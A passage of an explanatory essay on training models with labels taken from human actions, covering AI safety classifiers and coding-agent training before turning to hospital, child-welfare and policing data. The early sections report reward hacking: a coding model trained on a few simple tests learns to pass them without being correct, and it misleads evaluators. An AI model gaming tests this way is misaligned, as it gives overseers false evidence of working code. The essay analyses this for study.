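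Neither account says that Anthropic trains a model on users' approvals, but Anthropic does use human responses to evaluate the classifier. One test set contained 52 dangerous actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set left out dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed later, so the classifier's results may not hold for mistakes people overlook.

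Many users have also stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The remaining clicks therefore come only from users who still see prompts, and they exclude commands those users had already allowed, just as bail records exclude defendants whom judges jailed.

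### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a developer can check a model's answers with a program instead of relying on human judgements. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The result does not depend on how many programs have already been tested or how persuasive the code's comments are.

Cursor used this approach to train Composer 2.5. It gave an agent a working codebase with a large set of tests and asked it to remove particular features while keeping the rest functional. Composer then had to rebuild a missing feature, and the tests determined its reward. Cursor can create many such tasks without human ratings, but it found that creating them at large scale could cause unexpected reward hacking.

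A test checks a program only on the inputs it uses. A program that fails on 10% of possible inputs has an 81% chance of passing two randomly chosen tests (0.9²) but only a 3% chance of passing 34 (0.9³⁴). Training makes undetected failures more likely than these figures, because it favours programs whose failures are on inputs the tests don't cover.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the problems had 34 tests on average, but the reward used only the two simplest, to imitate hurried human checking. Training made the model's programs more likely to pass simple tests, including new ones that the evaluators wrote, but no more likely to be correct. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every evaluator's test but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set and failed the first test an evaluator tried. When Wen and colleagues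 trained on the true measure of correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the weakness was in the choice of tests.

Even a complete set of tests checks only what its writers thought to specify. Code can pass and still be hard to read or maintain, and the trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer reusable parts. Personal advice, which OpenAI says has become a common use of ChatGPT, has no equivalent of a unit test, so the reward still depends on someone's opinion of the answer.

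## How to detect and repair a target built from actions

Sometimes a developer should predict a person's response itself, and the target needs no repair. A manager deciding how many intensive care beds to staff next week needs a forecast of transfers, including precautionary ones, because every transferred patient takes up a bed.

A developer may also want a model to copy a trusted expert. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a model trained on specialists' decisions at a leading hospital could make scarce expertise available elsewhere.

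Another argument for learning from actions is that people notice things that no sensor records. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The workers hear the caller, but the county's risk model has only administrative records. The workers' decisions therefore contain information about the child that is nowhere else in the data.

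Workers' decisions can reflect information that is missing from the records, but the benefit to a model trained on those decisions is limited. Suppose two calls look identical in the records, and a worker sends someone to investigate only one of them because the caller sounded frightened. The model gives both calls the same score because the caller's tone isn't in its inputs. The worker's suspicion could be added as an input, but then the score would mainly be useful to people who don't already know about the suspicion. For example, a score that reflects a nurse's worry could help a doctor watching 200 patients from another floor, but not the nurse.

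An action is usually the right target if the user would still want to predict it after staff changed their behavior. Suppose staff start transferring half as many patients, although the patients are as ill as before. The bed manager wants the forecast to fall by half. A doctor who wants to know which patients are deteriorating wants the scores to stay the same, so for her a transfer is only a proxy. The hospital copying a specialist is in the doctor's position. It would not want the model to become careless if the specialist did, so it wants correct diagnoses and needs evidence that the specialist provides them.

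### Checking patients on whom nobody acted

If the target is the state, a hospital can find out how far actions depart from it by checking a random sample of patients. In the earlier example, staff acted on 13% of group B, and at least four explanations fitted the records equally well. Suppose the hospital now checks 200 random patients on whom nobody acted and 200 on whom staff did act. The last two columns show how many it should expect to be ill:

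| Share of B who are ill | Staff act on the ill | Staff act on the well | Ill among 200 with no action | Ill among 200 with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 5% | 25 | 138 |
| 9.4% | 90% | 5% | 2 | 130 |
| 40% | 25% | 5% | 69 | 154 |
| 20% | 65% | 0% | 16 | 200 |

In the first row, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill and staff act on 90 of them. That leaves 110 ill patients among the 870 on whom nobody acted, so a random sample of 200 from that group would contain about 25. In the second row, only about 9 of the 870 are ill, so the sample would contain about 2. The count would usually fall between 16 and 35 in the first case and between 0 and 5 in the second, so a sample this small is enough to show whether staff are missing many cases or illness is rarer.

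It is tempting to check only patients on whom staff acted, because they already have test results and detailed notes. But the expected counts for the first two rows would then be 138 and 130, too close to tell apart with a sample this size. Checking those patients is still useful for separating the first row from the last. The two samples together also give the share of B who are ill, once each is weighted by its share of the group:

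0.87 × 25/200 + 0.13 × 138/200 = 20%.

Discarding the predictions a model makes after the first human action, as in the sepsis evaluations, cannot replace this check, because patients whose sepsis everyone missed still count as healthy.

The checks have to be accurate. If a test detects 90% of illness but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people, the expected counts among patients with no action become 31 and 12 instead of 25 and 2. Reading charts afterwards may be less accurate, because nobody ordered the tests that would have revealed the missed illnesses. Rare conditions also need larger samples. If 200 checks find no one ill, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 missed patients in 10,000.

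Checking labels also takes expert time. If two specialists each spend 15 minutes on every patient, checking 400 patients takes 200 hours. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that qualified reviewers are scarce and panels of them are expensive. A few hundred verified labels are rarely enough to train a model, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel suggest using them to see which inputs help a model predict the true outcome (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, 2024).

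### A label closer to the state

If a better label is available, a developer can train on it instead. Pierson and colleagues did this with knee X-rays. Radiologists usually grade arthritis on a scale from the 1950s, and poorer patients report more pain than others with the same grade, according to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), a university news article. Some researchers had suggested that causes outside the knee, such as stress, might explain the difference.

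Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported in each knee. The data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, with 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for testing, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in reported pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Networks trained on a mix of patients also did better than networks trained on equally large samples that left out Black, poorer or less educated patients.

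Using patients' own reports of pain avoids relying on clinicians' assessments, which would be another label taken from human judgement. *PAINT* (2026), a paper on representing pain in medical texts, cites research documenting disparities in pain assessment and treatment by race, gender, age and language.

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that the result shows the pain is "in the knee". That is probably true of part of the gap, but the increase from 9% to 43% doesn't prove it. A network can use anything in an X-ray that is associated with reported pain, so if the image reveals a patient's weight or race, the network could predict more pain for some groups without detecting any joint damage. More than half of the gap also remains unexplained.

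The better label depends on the decision. Reported pain is more useful than an arthritis grade for finding patients who are suffering, but a surgeon also needs to know whether a new knee would relieve the pain.

### Correcting with measured error rates

If no better label exists, a developer can keep the action label and correct for its errors. An audit makes this easier because it measures the error rates that the standard noise corrections require. If the hospital finds that staff act on 45% of the ill in group B and 5% of the well, it can convert a score s into a risk:

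(s − 0.05)/0.40.

A score of 0.25 then means a risk of 50%. With group A's rates of 90% and 5%, the same score would mean a risk of only 24%, so using one correction for both groups would leave much of the error uncorrected.

The correction fails if the rates also vary within group B. In the earlier example, the 45% was an average. Staff acted on 90% of ill patients with textbook symptoms but on only 5% of those with unusual symptoms. The formula gives absurd results for two patients who are both certainly ill:

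| Symptoms | Score | "Corrected" risk |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.90 | 213% |
| Unusual | 0.05 | 0% |

A developer who sees a risk of 213% can tell that something is wrong, but a risk of 0% looks normal. A larger audit could measure the rates separately for each kind of symptom, but it would not fix the scores of patients with unusual symptoms. Staff act on 5% of these patients whether or not they are ill, so the actions contain no information about which of them are ill.

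### Learning from experts where they agree

The Allegheny County hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, and the county's model predicts whether an investigation will end with the authorities removing the child from home. Removal is a serious event with a clear record, but some children at risk need support for their family instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that predicting only removals could lead the county to overlook these children.

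They propose combining the recorded outcomes with call workers' decisions:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions.
2. Select the calls for which it predicts one decision with a probability of at least 95%.
3. Drop any call for which that confidence depends on only one or a few workers.
4. Use the workers' decision as the label for the calls that remain, and the recorded outcome for all others.

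The third step is necessary because only one worker assesses each call and shifts are not assigned at random. If one person takes most of the calls on Sunday nights, decisions about those calls may be predictable because of that person's habits. The method estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more in training.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the idea on emergency department records with 20 simulated experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but they assumed that patients in severe pain or over 65 needed priority too. The table shows the AUROC for predicting who needed priority:

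| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on decisions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about most patients, guess about the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method can ignore a strong bias as long as the bias doesn't make decisions nearly certain. When every expert turns away every woman, the experts agree perfectly and the model learns the prejudice. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but decision records can't confirm this.

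Switching from outcomes to combined labels changed the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points in the last scenario, compared with 10 and 19 points in the other two with biased experts. Such a large change may be a warning sign, but it doesn't prove bias, since correcting an unfair label can also change who gets selected.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the combined labels on 46,544 real calls from before the county introduced its model. In the highest-scoring quarter of investigated calls, training on the combined labels instead of removals alone considerably raised the share in which a social worker confirmed the report or the family was offered services. The model still predicted removals about as well. Choosing calls by the new scores did not seem to change racial disparities much.

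This is good evidence that removals leave out something the county's staff care about. It is weaker evidence that the new model would protect more children, because confirming a report and offering services are also staff decisions, recorded only for calls the county investigated. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, added labels only for calls that workers almost always dismissed. It made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data, probably because there were few such calls.

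The method also misses much of what workers learn on the phone. If a caller's tone leads workers to decide differently on calls with similar records, their decisions are hard to predict, so the labels for those calls still come from the recorded outcome.

### Correcting several problems at once

A label's error rates can also depend on what staff decided. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data on medical spending as a measure of need. Among patients outside the care-management programme, spending wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, it wrongly indicated high need for 64% and missed 13%. Closer supervision may have raised the cost of caring for enrolled patients, whatever their need.

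A single correction for label errors would therefore be wrong for enrolled patients. Correcting only for the effect of treatment would leave the label errors in place. Guerdan and colleagues combine the corrections. To predict need without the programme, their method does three things:

- It trains only on patients who were not enrolled.
- It gives more weight to the kinds of patient who usually were enrolled. If 80% of one kind enrolled, each of the remaining 20% counts five times.
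- It corrects the loss using the error rates for patients who were not enrolled.

The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both enrolment and later health, and that every kind of patient had some chance of staying out of the programme. The pneumonia data would not meet the second condition if every asthma patient received aggressive care. The basic version also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who received the same decision, though Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining it with corrections for different groups.

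They tested several methods on simulated data with five combinations of error rates. The task was to predict the true outcome without treatment:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 47–56% |
| True outcomes, ignoring the effect of treatment | 60–62% |
| Accounts for treatment but not label errors | 51–75% |
| Full correction, estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Full correction, known error rates | 73–75% |
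| True outcomes without treatment, known for everyone | 77% |

Accounting only for treatment reached 75% when false positives and false negatives were equally common, slightly better than the full correction. Equal error rates leave the best cut-off at 0.5, so there was little to correct. When the rates were unequal, this approach did worse, falling to 51% in one case.

Most developers don't know the error rates in their labels, but they can estimate them if they know the true risk at two points, such as for patients with no risk and patients certain to have the condition. Guerdan and colleagues tried this with data from 12,994 people in an Oregon health insurance lottery, after adding label errors of known size. The highest estimated risk of developing a chronic condition in any group was about 85%, so corrections that assumed some group was certain to develop one were biased. A correction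 that combined a no-risk group with the true average rate worked well.

A random verified sample can supply that average. Without one, the developer has to rely on assumptions they can't test with the recorded labels. The Oregon experiment also used artificial errors of the kind the method assumes, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle the errors in real hospital records.

### Inputs that make the prediction worse

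Developers often give a model every input that improves its accuracy on held-out data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is a proxy, an extra input can make the model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the state that the label stands for.

Suppose that residents of two districts commit an average of 10 minor offences each over five years. Police detect 10% of offences in one district and 30% in the other, and each detection leads to an arrest. Now take two people with three past arrests each:

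| | Lightly policed district | Heavily policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the past five years | 3 | 3 |
| Expected offences in the next five years | 17 | 10 |
| Expected arrests in the next five years | 1.7 | 3.0 |

These figures assume each person offends at a steady rate, and rates follow a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of about 7. Three arrests in the lightly policed district suggest more offending, because police there miss more of it. A model given only the arrest records gives both people the same score. If it is also given the district, it predicts arrests more accurately, but ranks the person who will probably offend less as the higher risk.

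A simple case shows when this happens. Among people who are alike on the other inputs, suppose that raising the new input by one unit changes the model's prediction by c and the average true outcome by b. If both relationships are straight lines, adding the input changes the mean squared error on the true outcome in proportion to

c² − 2bc.

The error rises if b is zero or has the opposite sign to c, the condition Zanger-Tishler and colleagues emphasise. It also rises when the signs match but b is less than half the size of c. For example, if night-time lowers a patient's predicted chance of transfer by 10 percentage points (c), including the hour helps only if the true risk of deterioration (b) is more than 5 points lower at night. When the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, b equals c and extra inputs generally help.

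Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted reoffending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The fuller model predicted it better if people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

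For medical spending, where more direct information about need was available, they trained two models to predict future costs from a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Because the 22 inputs were removed together, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse. The count of conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it depends on diagnosis.

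A developer can learn c, but not b, from data on the proxy alone. They can estimate b from a verified sample or, if that is impossible, test whether the choice of inputs holds up under a range of plausible assumptions.

### Changing how the data are collected

A hospital can also start collecting better data by testing every patient who worries a doctor and a random 5% of the others. Each randomly tested patient then represents 20 patients. If the hospital tests 400 of 8,000 apparently healthy patients and 8 are positive, about 160 of the 8,000 probably have the disease. Random testing also gives every kind of patient some chance of being tested. Weighting methods require this, and doctors' usual choices may not provide it.

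To limit a feedback loop, the hospital could hide the model's scores for a random share of patients and use their records for retraining or evaluation. This can leave few sepsis cases to work with. If the hospital hides the scores of 5% of 20,000 patients, and 3% of those 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the evaluation has only 30 positives. An AUROC of 0.80 would then have a margin of error of about 0.10. Hiding scores also removes only the model's direct influence. Staff may still treat these patients differently because of what they have learned from alerts about others, and the records still reflect staff habits.

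Hiding a model's scores from clinicians is easier to justify while nobody knows whether its alerts help. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both evaluated Epic's second sepsis model in 2026 with its scores hidden. Once a trial has shown that a model saves lives, withholding its alerts for some patients to get cleaner labels is much harder to defend.

Developers can also plant cases with a known answer, as Anthropic did when it measured how often testers refused dangerous commands. This works well in software, where a planted command can be harmless. A hospital can't plant a septic patient, but it can ask staff to judge written cases, though this has the same limits as the survey of when clinicians would start antibiotics.

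Staff could also record when and why they first became concerned. Suppose a nurse becomes worried at 02:00 because a patient seems confused, a doctor decides on antibiotics at 05:00, and the patient receives them at 07:00. A label based on the treatment captures only the last of these times. With all three, a developer can separate the delay in deciding from the delay in giving the drug, and can see which of the model's scores came before anyone was worried. But busy staff may fill in the times afterwards or leave them blank. Even the nurse's concern began after the illness did, and a patient who worried nobody will have no entry.

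Random checks have ethical limits too. A blood test is a small burden, and an audit may benefit the 25 ill patients it finds. A biopsy carries more risk, and a child-abuse investigation is a serious intrusion on a family nobody has reason to suspect. A second call worker could instead review a random sample of dismissed calls, but this would add another opinion from someone who hasn't seen the home.

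Some outcomes can't be collected at all. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* mentions that New Hampshire can deny bail to people arrested for murder, and a court could hardly release some of them at random to collect the missing outcomes. If experts always make the same decision about a group, one option the paper proposes is for the model to give no score and leave those cases to people.
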